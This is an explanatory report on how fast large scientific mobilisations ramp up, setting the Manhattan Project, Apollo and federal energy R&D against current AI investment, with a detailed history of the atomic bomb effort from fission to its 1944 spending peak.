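# Sudden large-scale mobilisations of science, from the Manhattan Project to AI, and what they show about the speed of investment

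## What counts as a mobilisation and how its speed is measured

A scientific mobilisation turns research by a few people into a national effort within two or three years. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, is the standard example. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, is usually the second. Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) has since grown so quickly that forecasters and government officials compare it with both.

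Big science projects normally spend far less per year than the Manhattan Project did. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on when AI research might become ripe for a crash programme, lists the costs of ordinary megaprojects. The Human Genome Project took 13 years at about $400 million a year in 2020 money. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, took about ten years to build at an average of $475 million a year, shared among several countries. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy.

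Whether effort in a field can grow from minimal to very large within a few years is a separate question from whether progress rises with it. An organisation can also receive money faster than it can spend it well, so three speeds need to be measured separately: how fast money can arrive, how fast people can put it to good use, and how fast results follow. Money arriving quickly implies little about how quickly results follow.

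### Lag and ramp

A mobilisation is a rise of at least tenfold, within a few years, in the money or people devoted to one scientific or technical goal. The tenfold threshold is a convention, but a demanding one. To reach it in three years, a programme must double in size about every 11 months. An agency whose budget doubles in five years is growing fast by the standards of public finance but is still far below the threshold.

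This report measures the speed of each mobilisation in two parts. The commitment lag is the time from the discovery that makes a goal conceivable to the decision to fund it at full scale. The ramp is the growth of spending or staff from that decision to the peak. We separate them because officials may hesitate for years and then increase a budget tenfold in a single year, and one figure for the whole period would hide that difference.

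Dating the decision takes judgement. President Roosevelt tentatively approved the atomic bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval in December 1942, so historians who agree on the events can still differ by eleven months on the lag.

### Doubling time

One can state a ramp as a multiple per year or as a doubling time, and the second makes it easier to compare growth over periods of different length:

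doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(final level ÷ starting level)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings. For example, a hypothetical field that grows from 1 full-time researcher in January to 32 a year later has doubled five times (2, 4, 8, 16, 32). Twelve months divided by five gives one doubling every 2.4 months.

A doubling time can also be converted into a yearly multiple by raising 2 to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, reports in *AI data centers* that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth factor of about 3.3 a year.

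Doubling times are sensitive to small counting errors when the starting level is low. If the invented field had actually begun with 2 researchers, because someone had overlooked a colleague working on the problem part of the week, the same year would contain four doublings of three months each. The doubling time is also an average, so it would be the same if the field had reached 16 people by March and then grown slowly to 32. It doesn't measure size either, since growth from $1 million to $32 million has the same doubling time as growth from $1 billion to $32 billion over the same period.

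### Four ways to rank the same programmes

Using size as a criterion also has problems. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares these three American efforts for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The third is the energy research that the federal government expanded after the 1973 oil embargo.

| Programme | Total, 2008 dollars | Average per year, 2008 dollars | Share of federal outlays, peak year | Share of GDP, peak year |
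|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research has the largest total but ranks last on every other measure, because its spending was spread over 35 years. Apollo ranks first relative to federal outlays (what the government spends in a year) and ties with the atomic bomb relative to GDP. The comparison also depends on which years are counted. In its six highest years, 1975 to 1980, energy research averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo, but its peak-year share of GDP was only a quarter of Apollo's. This is partly because Apollo's spending peaked sharply in 1966, at more than twice the programme's yearly average in current dollars.

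A project's share of GDP is a better guide to national effort than its inflation-adjusted cost. *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, by Officer and Williamson, uses the example of the Empire State Building, which cost about $41 million in 1931. Adjusted by the GDP deflator, a price index covering all of a country's output, that is about $507 million in 2011 money. The same share of GDP in 2011 would be about $8.1 billion, sixteen times as much. The first figure is the cost of the same bundle of goods at 2011 prices, while the second reflects how much of the nation's output the project absorbed.

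Share of outlays brings in something else, the size of government. Dividing Stine's two percentages for each programme shows how much: federal outlays come to roughly 40% of GDP in the atomic project's peak year and 18% in Apollo's. A billion dollars was easier to lose in a wartime budget. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), national defence alone took more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944. (A note under Stine's table dates the Manhattan peak to 1946, after the fighting had ended. The percentages fit 1943 or 1944 much better.)

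Measuring defence spending per service member changes the ranking again, putting the Second World War, the largest military effort in American history, below the mostly peaceful 1990s. The number of Americans on active duty rose from under 500,000 in 1940 to 12 million in 1945, and spending for each of them was about half what it was in the 1990s.

The most useful single figure for comparisons across eighty years is peak share, which is spending in the largest single year divided by that year's GDP. It doesn't measure how long the peak lasted, and it depends on which spending is counted as part of the programme. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give 0.8% for the Apollo era, twice Stine's figure, partly because they count all of NASA, the American space agency. Stine's budget numbers, with $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion going to Apollo in 1966, would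 put the whole agency nearer 0.6%, so counting all of NASA explains about half the gap and different budget data presumably explain the rest. The dollar value of a fixed share also rises as the economy grows. Levin and Maas's figure was $80 billion, and Berg and Ho got about $122 billion from the same calculation five years later.

### Construction, research and who pays

Much of the money in a mobilisation pays for buildings and machinery, so official statistics separate the conduct of research and development (R&D) from "R&D plant". *Definitions of Research and Development*, compiled by NCSES, the US government's statistical centre for science, sets out the rules. Under the international standard, an activity counts as R&D if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. R&D plant covers physical assets with a useful life of two years or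 more, such as laboratories, land and major instruments, and can include a sewer line or housing at a remote site. The American budget rules exclude tooling and the preparation of production facilities from R&D. Under those rules, much of an atomic bomb project, including its factories for enriched uranium and plutonium, would count as construction and manufacture.

Construction can expand faster than research because, once a design exists, a government can buy steel and hire contractors in bulk, whereas an experienced researcher takes years to train. A tenfold rise in spending may therefore include a much smaller rise in research. Under the definition in Eurostat's *Capital expenditure for R&D* (2022), statisticians also record the full price of an asset in the year of purchase instead of spreading it over the asset's life, so measured capital expenditure (capex, money spent on lasting assets)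 rises and falls more steeply than the use of the equipment.

Measuring AI capex takes particular care. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, examine the figures analysts quote most often, which cover spending by the "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. These totals combine data-centre structures, land, servers and networking equipment. They overstate AI spending by including assets bought for other purposes, but they also increasingly miss some of it because the companies lease capacity from others. Statistics on data-centre construction leave out the equipment inside, which accounts for most of the value.

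Epoch AI estimates the American total differently, by adding data-centre construction, networking equipment, and computer investment above its 2015 to 2022 trend. The result is in current dollars, so it understates growth in the quantity of computing equipment, because each generation of chips does more for the money. It overstates growth in the amount of construction, because building costs are rising.

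Public and private funding also differ in ways that affect measurement. A legislature votes money for a public programme on a known date, and in the atomic and lunar cases the government was the only customer and did not need to make a profit. Private investors spend in expectation of revenue and can stop when that expectation changes, so a private ramp may have no single decision that marks its start. Private spending also cannot be meaningfully measured as a share of federal outlays. It can be counted twice, because a developer's payments to a cloud company and that company's chip purchases can cover the same computers.

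In 2020 Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-size AI effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, and assumed that private funders effectively could not afford one. That assumption now looks wrong, because by the third quarter of 2026 a single developer, Anthropic, was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

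### What AI developers buy

AI developers spend mostly on chips, data centres, electricity and researchers, and computing is by far the largest expense. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to computing for research and training, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. These estimates rest on press reports of the company's projections. The costs also come early, as Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power needs about $38 billion up front and then about $0.9 billion a year to operate.

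Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Berg and Ho use a figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Training compute is only part of the computing a developer pays for. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and basic research.

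The stated goal of much of this spending is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in all or nearly all cognitive work. This goal leaves more room for argument about whether it has been met than "land a man on the Moon" did.

### Why progress may not keep pace

Doubling every input to a factory should at least double its output, because one can build a second factory beside the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is mostly worthless. The second team helps only if someone can divide the problem, coordinate the parts and combine the results.

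Levin and Maas call this divisibility the "surface area" of a problem, meaning the extent to which many people can work on it at once. They argue that the United States could have devoted 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of its GDP to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935. The basic science was immature, and nobody had yet broken the task into problems, such as isotope separation or metallurgy, that engineers could work on in parallel. They use "runway" for the later stage, when the remaining problems are defined well enough for a very large project to finish the work quickly.

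Even on the runway some steps have to wait for others. Serial time is the time that more money cannot remove because one step needs the result of another. A simple model shows its weight. Let a project need S years of serial time and W team-years of work that divides perfectly among n teams. Then

time to completion = S + W ÷ n

With invented values of 2 years for S and 40 team-years for W, ten teams finish in 6 years, twenty in 4, forty in 3 and four hundred in 2.1. The last tenfold increase in effort, which is itself a full mobilisation, therefore saves less than eleven months. The model also overstates the benefit of adding teams, since it ignores duplicated work and the time spent on coordination.

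In AI, serial time includes the trial runs that developers make before committing to a much larger training run. Berg and Ho give these runs as one reason a state project might speed up progress less than its budget suggests. The size of S for a given goal is usually unknown in advance, and disagreement about it explains much of why some people expect money to produce fast progress and others do not.

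### The facts to compare

Mobilisations can be compared by their trigger, commitment lag, ramp, peak share, staff numbers, main bottleneck and result. The trigger is the discovery or threat that started the mobilisation. Staff numbers matter as well as money because the two can grow at different rates. The main bottleneck may be scientific knowledge, a material, a factory or a regulator's approval, and it often shifts as a project advances. The result needs checking against the original goal, which is easy for a bomb but hard for energy policy, where Stine found at least three aims that did not always agree: a diversity of resources and technologies, commercial viability, and environmental protection.

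In all three programmes Stine studied, funding fell about as abruptly as it had risen, so the staff and plants assembled for a peak year may have had work for only a few years after it.

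## From the discovery of fission to the decision to build, 1938–1942

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and President Roosevelt approved money for full-scale bomb factories in December 1942, so the Manhattan Project had a commitment lag of about four years. The American effort was small for most of that time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), which compares the five countries that pursued the weapon, reports that the US government spent about $15 million on it between October 1939 and September 1942. The government spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

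### Fission and the chain reaction

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, isotopes that differ in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei were splitting in two and releasing a large amount of energy. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without recognising it, according to the US Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010).

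Each fission also releases neutrons, usually two. If both split further nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at every step. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so about 81 doublings would split them all. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain it. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all reached the same idea within about a week.

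A chain reaction was hard to achieve because uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons without splitting, which stops the reaction in an ordinary block of uranium. Physicists saw two ways round this. One was to slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. This requires a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen). The resulting device is a nuclear reactor, which they called a pile. The other was to separate the uranium-235 from the uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%, so separation would be slow and expensive.

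A pile was far too large to be a bomb, but in 1941 it gained a second use, as a source of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley identified this new element, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Plutonium too could fuel a bomb, and chemists could separate it from uranium.

### The Uranium Committee

Szilard feared a German bomb and tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team published measurements in April 1939 showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject.

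In August 1939, Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to Roosevelt, presented it on 11 October. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but agreed the next day that the government should look into the matter.

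The result was a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, mainly for the pile experiments that Fermi and Szilard were running at Columbia University. The first government money, $6,000, followed in February 1940.

The committee's caution matched expert opinion. In 1939 Fermi thought a bomb unlikely. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought building one would require turning the United States into one huge factory. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of the critical mass, the smallest quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. His estimate was 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a casing that reflected neutrons back, both too heavy for any aircraft of the time.

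In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, a science administrator in Washington, obtained Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee. The committee took over the uranium work, which no longer had to rely on the military for funds. Even with better access to money, the programme moved slowly enough that Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began lobbying in early 1941 to speed it up.

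Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its panel, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, reported in May 1941 that a bomb was unlikely before 1945 and discussed only bombs that used slow neutrons. A second review in July supported continued research but could not promise immediate applications. Neither report gave Bush the evidence he wanted that uranium would matter in a war the United States might soon enter.

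### The Frisch–Peierls estimate

The evidence came from Britain. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published a theory of critical mass in autumn 1939 but left out the numbers because the quantities he needed were only roughly known. Around February 1940 Frisch, who had also moved to Britain, asked him what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235.

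They set out their answer in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, which they sent to the British government in secret. A ball of uranium reaches its critical size when fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface. Frisch and Peierls calculated that this happens at a radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They put the mean free path at 2.6 cm:

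critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

A metal ball of that radius weighs about 600 grams, so they gave the critical size as roughly a pound.

They also explained why a bomb needed fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, each step of the chain reaction takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. The uranium would heat up, expand and let its neutrons escape long before much of it had split, so the explosion would be little better than an ordinary one. With fast neutrons, each step takes about 2.6 billionths of a second, so the 81 doublings would take roughly a fifth of a millionth of a second.

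Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass by a factor of about 30. They assumed a likelihood of fission about three times too high, which made the mean free path, and therefore the critical radius, three times too short. Because mass depends on the cube of the radius, this made their critical mass 3³, or 27, times too small. But the true figure was still in kilograms, whereas Perrin's estimate had been in tons, so their main conclusion that an aircraft could carry the weapon still held.

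### The MAUD report and the approvals of 1941 and 1942

The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. Its report of July 1941 estimated that the critical mass was ten kilograms and that a bomb could be built in about two years. It also estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American uranium-235 plants eventually cost more than 40 times that.

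Accounts differ on how the report came to influence Washington. In Ord's version, which relies heavily on Richard Rhodes's histories, Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded. He told Lawrence about the results, and both men argued the case in Washington. Gosling instead emphasises the draft that Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, received from their London office in July, days after the second disappointing review. They started work immediately.

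Both accounts can be true, since Briggs could have withheld from the scientists a report that his superiors had already read. But Oliphant matters more in one than in the other. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, less than three months after the draft arrived, so Briggs cannot have delayed the top-level decision for long.

Roosevelt committed himself in stages. In October 1941 he told Bush to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production. Compton's third review, in November, broadly confirmed the British conclusions and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. Roosevelt approved the report in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. In March he asked for the whole effort to move quickly. By May, Bush's section leaders had four methods of making bomb material and could not tell which was best, so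 they recommended pursuing all four. The Army took over construction that summer and in September appointed Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, to take charge.

On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building for plutonium production. Fermi's pile in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day, at half a watt. On 28 December Roosevelt approved a plan that itemised $500 million of spending.

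December 1942 is a better date than January for measuring the commitment lag, although Gosling argues that no single decision created the project and that the essential pieces were in place by January. Roosevelt had endorsed a goal by then, but nobody had yet chosen the production methods, and total spending was still tiny compared with what he approved in December.

### Five countries to 1942

The United States was neither the first to start nor, for some time, the most committed. Ord treats the five national programmes as a kind of natural experiment, because scientists in each country worked on the same physical problem under different conditions.

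| Country | First official effort | Scale by 1942 | Main errors and shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1939 | Moderate, with no expansion to full scale | Wrong measurement of graphite; inefficient reactor layout; apparently no plan for a fast-neutron bomb |
| Britain | 1940 | Moderate, and ahead on theory | Wrong measurement of graphite; too little spare industry |
| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | Too little uranium |
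| Soviet Union | 1939 | Low priority after the German invasion of 1941 | Inefficient reactor layout; too little uranium |
| United States | 1939 | $15 million by September, then full scale | Official reviews considered only slow-neutron bombs until 1941 |

Germany moved fastest. According to The New York Review of Books, scientists including Paul Harteck were telling the army by the end of April 1939 that uranium could be used as an explosive, and by August the army had a research programme under the physicist Kurt Diebner. German physicists understood by July 1940 that a reactor could make material for a bomb. In April 1942 they ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans achieved the same.

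A mistake about graphite set the German project back considerably. German and British scientists both concluded from their measurements that graphite was a poor moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found out and relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The measurement wasn't especially difficult, and Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, but nobody in Germany seems to have noticed.

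Reactor layout was a similar problem. Natural uranium mixed uniformly with a moderator captures too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In July 1939 Szilard realised that a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator would work better. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures and concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, an error they corrected through espionage in 1943. The Germans mostly tested alternating layers of uranium and moderator, and first tried a lattice in February 1945.

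Accounts of the American error differ. Ord writes that the programme overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British pointed it out. Gosling says that physicists already knew in 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons but had no enriched uranium to test the idea. Either way, the reviewers advising Bush in May 1941 had not yet considered the design that would work.

Five cases are too few to isolate a cause, and these five were not independent, because Britain and the United States shared results. Ord doubts that the Americans would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Resources also differed greatly. The Americans had 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore stored on Staten Island in 1942, while the Soviet programme had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943. The comparison does show that an early start was not enough. Germany had a two-year lead in political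 commitment and lost it, partly through mistakes that repeating an experiment could have exposed.

### Fear of a German bomb

Most of the scientists who campaigned for an American or British bomb believed they were racing Germany. Frisch and Peierls had no information about German work, but they thought a German programme was "quite conceivable" because all the relevant data had been published, and a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. They argued that no shelter would protect against the weapon, so the best reply was to threaten to retaliate with the same weapon. Since producing the uranium would take at least months, they thought Britain would have to start before it had any proof.

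Einstein's letter warned of a German bomb in 1939, but it led only to a committee and $6,000. The same fear had a much larger effect after 1941 because American officials by then also believed that someone could finish a bomb during the war. German leaders had much the same physics available but less reason to hurry, because they doubted that anyone else would succeed in time.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022) argues that mistaken fears about foreign technology have led the United States to rush into weapons it didn't necessarily need. In the atomic case, Germany declined in June 1942 to expand its research into a production programme. Its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The United States made its largest commitments in the following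 months, mistakenly believing that Germany was still competing. On this view, the race mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by as much as a decade.

The dates support part of this argument. Roosevelt's approvals of October 1941, January 1942 and March 1942 came before the German decision, when the two programmes were close. The December 1942 approval and nearly all the spending came after it. So the early decisions rested on a reasonable guess about an active rival, and the mistake was failing to learn that the situation had changed.

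It is disputed whether anyone on the Allied side could have learned in 1942 that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb. Arnold Kramish claimed in a 1986 book that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence inside Germany, had reported the decision. The conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls Kramish's claims "thinly documented", and Harry Lustig later asked historians to help get Rosbaud's file released.

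Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) goes further, claiming that by the summer of 1942 the British knew from a source at the Norwegian plant that heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, one of them purely academic. This suggested small-scale research, and the article says the British did not share this information with the Americans. Even if that is correct, the shipments could reveal only the state of the reactor work and would not have ruled out a hidden plant for separating uranium-235, which Frisch and Peierls had feared.

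American officials were also poorly equipped to judge German progress. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes scientific intelligence, the assessment of a country's laboratories and researchers, as an entirely new field at the time. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no meaningful progress, but Groves would not rely on an absence of evidence. Ord finds it surprising that two governments so afraid of a German bomb spied so little on the programme.

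Ord considers the race reasonable given what people knew, since Germany had started early and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the Manhattan Project. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail. Both judgements are defensible, because Ord judges the decision by the information available at the time and Einstein judged it by the result. Better intelligence would not necessarily have slowed the race. Before 1942, knowing Germany's actual progress would probably have hurried the Americans, and in 1942, knowing American plans might have led Germany to expand its own programme.

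### Where the four years went

About 15 months passed between the discovery of fission and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and another 16 before the MAUD report. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt within three months, and full funding followed almost 15 months after that. Nearly two-thirds of the time from discovery to full funding therefore passed before anyone had given the American government a credible case that a practical bomb was possible.

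More money would have helped in places, for example by providing enriched samples so that physicists could test fast fission directly. But Frisch and Peierls needed only published data and a formula Peierls already had, and a larger budget for Briggs's committee would not obviously have led someone to ask Frisch's question sooner.

A few advocates also mattered, though their role is easy to overstate. Ord lists Szilard, Oliphant and Lawrence among those who sped up the American programme, but admits that such a list favours people whose actions were easy to observe. He also counts Bush among those who held it back, whereas Gosling's history describes Bush as the official who kept asking for better evidence and acted as soon as he had it. The war makes the advocates' influence harder to judge. Roosevelt authorised the expanded research two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but he approved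 the factories when the United States was already at war, and no one can say how long that approval would have taken in peacetime.

The estimate that persuaded Washington was also far too low. The expected cost rose from $20 million in the MAUD report to $50–100 million in Compton's review and $500 million in Bush's plan of December 1942, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion. Bush might have found the MAUD report much harder to use if the British committee had known the real cost in 1941.

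## The Manhattan Project at full scale, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project spent $2.0 million in January 1943, the month after Roosevelt approved the factories. It spent $41.3 million that August and $111.4 million in August 1944, the most in any month. These figures come from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World*. Stan Norris copied out their monthly ledger in a comment on the historian Wellerstein's 2013 post, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

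| Year | Spending | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 (August to December) | $16.1 million | – |
| 1943 | $344.6 million | 21.4 |
| 1944 | $939.4 million | 2.7 |
| 1945 | $610.3 million | 0.65 |
| 1946 | $281.0 million | 0.46 |

The first multiple partly reflects how the spending was recorded. Of the 1942 total, $15 million was a single transfer to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that had been running the uranium research. Without that transfer, the 1942 total is $1.1 million and the multiple is about 300. Ord cites the same page of Hewlett and Anderson for the $15 million he says the government spent before September 1942, so his figure may be this transfer and not a full count of early research costs.

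The monthly figures are a better guide to the ramp. From January to August 1943:

$41.29 million ÷ $2.01 million ≈ 20.5, or 4.4 doublings

7 months ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.6 months per doubling

Spending therefore doubled about every seven weeks. This figure depends heavily on the starting month. Spending had already reached $6.8 million in February, and counting from then gives a doubling time of 2.3 months. From January 1943 to the peak in August 1944, spending rose 55-fold, doubling every 3.3 months on average, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year.

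Most of this growth was over by November 1943, when the project spent $68.0 million. The monthly average for 1944 was $78 million, 15% higher. Spending spiked in August 1944, but it was below $75 million in both July and September, and the peak quarter was April to June. The project was close to its full rate of spending less than a year after Roosevelt approved it, but took another 20 months to produce a bomb.

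The ledger also confirms that spending peaked in 1944, not in 1946 as stated in the note in Stine's report. Totals for the project differ mainly because they end at different dates. The ledger reaches $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Ord's total of $1.83 billion ends in August 1945 and includes $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews.

### A small part of the war

Ord puts the project's peak share of GDP, in 1944, at about 0.4%, the same as Stine's figure. Elsewhere in his report he gives "about a two-thousandth of GDP", or 0.05%, which is an eighth of that. The lower number looks like a slip, since his detailed section on costs supports the higher one.

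National defence took more than 40% of GDP in 1944, so the bomb accounted for roughly a hundredth of military spending. The United States spent $296 billion on the war, and Ord finds that the bomb's total cost equalled nine days of that spending. The country spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb, and nearly three times as much on clothing.

The wartime government was already spending so much that it could add the atomic project without publicly choosing between the bomb and other spending. Peak share is therefore a good measure of how much of the economy a programme used, but a poor guide to how hard it was to fund.

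### Half a million workers

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, almost one in every thousand Americans and about one in every five hundred workers. This figure excludes several thousand military staff and everyone at other companies who made the project's steel, pumps and electrical equipment.

About four times as many people worked on the project at some point, because so many left. Monthly turnover among construction workers averaged 17% at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, and 20% at Hanford, Washington, where it made plutonium. At 20%, a contractor who wants to keep 10,000 workers on site for a year has to hire 24,000 replacements.

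Living conditions contributed to turnover at Hanford, where builders lived in tents and barracks with little to do. Gosling reports that turnover dropped substantially after managers added recreation and raised pay. Three Hanford construction workers resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. Illness was the most common reason, at 26% of resignations, while only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages. Turnover among the workers who operated the Oak Ridge plants was much lower, at 6.6% a month.

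Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, which he rounds to half a million. His method is approximate because it assumes a turnover of 17% throughout, although the averages behind that number include the mass departures after the war, and because it double-counts anyone who left and came back. Ord estimates the labour at about 220,000 person-years. Together the two estimates imply that people stayed for just over five months on average.

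Planners also underestimated how many people they would need to house. They designed the town of Oak Ridge for about 13,000 residents, and by September 1945 it had 75,000.

### What the money bought

Ord's breakdown of the cost runs to the end of 1945:

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 60% |
| – gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) | 26% |
| – electromagnetic plant (Y-12) | 24% |
| – everything else at Oak Ridge | 10% |
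| Hanford | 20% |
| Special materials and heavy water | 6% |
| Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Air Force costs | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |

About two-thirds of the money went into building facilities and one-third into operating them, and person-years were split the same way. At the gaseous diffusion plant, construction accounted for 89% of the cost.

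Uranium-235 cost about three times as much to produce as plutonium and yielded fewer bombs. With hindsight, the government could have saved more than half the money by building only the plutonium plant at Hanford. But in 1942 nobody had made more than a microscopic sample of plutonium, and the simplest plutonium bomb later proved unworkable.

### Insight and grind

Ord distinguishes "insight" from "grind". Insight is sudden progress by highly talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that a government can buy with large amounts of money or less skilled labour. Most tasks fall between the two.

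Separating uranium isotopes was mostly laborious work. Physicists understood the main methods by 1940, and the difficulty was using them on an enormous scale. Thousands of people could build and run identical machines side by side, so the work also had what Levin and Maas call a large surface area. Designing the plutonium bomb required much more insight, and Ord doubts that it would have been ready in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

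Scientific work at Los Alamos and elsewhere took only 8% of the budget, which greatly understates the scientists' importance. Their share was small because there were few of them and their salaries were tiny compared with the cost of a factory. The Atomic Heritage Foundation told Ord that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part across the country, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's employment chart, which shows at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and related sites at any one time. But the chart excludes soldiers, and the foundation counts everyone who took part over the years.

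More money could do little to increase the supply of scientists. Radar and other wartime projects needed the same people, so a higher salary might move a physicist from radar to the bomb, but it would not produce another one before the war ended. The United States had a relatively large supply because it had many well-funded universities and because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe.

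This scarcity pushed up pay, according to the personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project. Scientists often demanded more than officials thought justified, and the officials paid because the project could not succeed without them. In the autumn of 1944, when Los Alamos was still short of physicists, Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, transferred as many scientists as he could from the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, because there were few left to recruit elsewhere.

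A large enough effort can sometimes make up for a missing insight. In November 1942, the project gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges, which spin a gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves outwards. The test machines kept shaking themselves to pieces. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with existing engineering techniques, and the machines proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime researchers could have done the same if they had not settled so early on one basic design. The United States could manage without centrifuges because it could afford to build less efficient plants.

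### Parallel routes

After dropping the centrifuge, the project took its three remaining methods straight to full-scale production. Two of them enriched uranium. The electromagnetic method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. A single instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram of uranium-235. Even after Lawrence's laboratory improved the equipment, the first plan for the Oak Ridge plant called for 2,000 sources and collectors to separate 100 grams a day.

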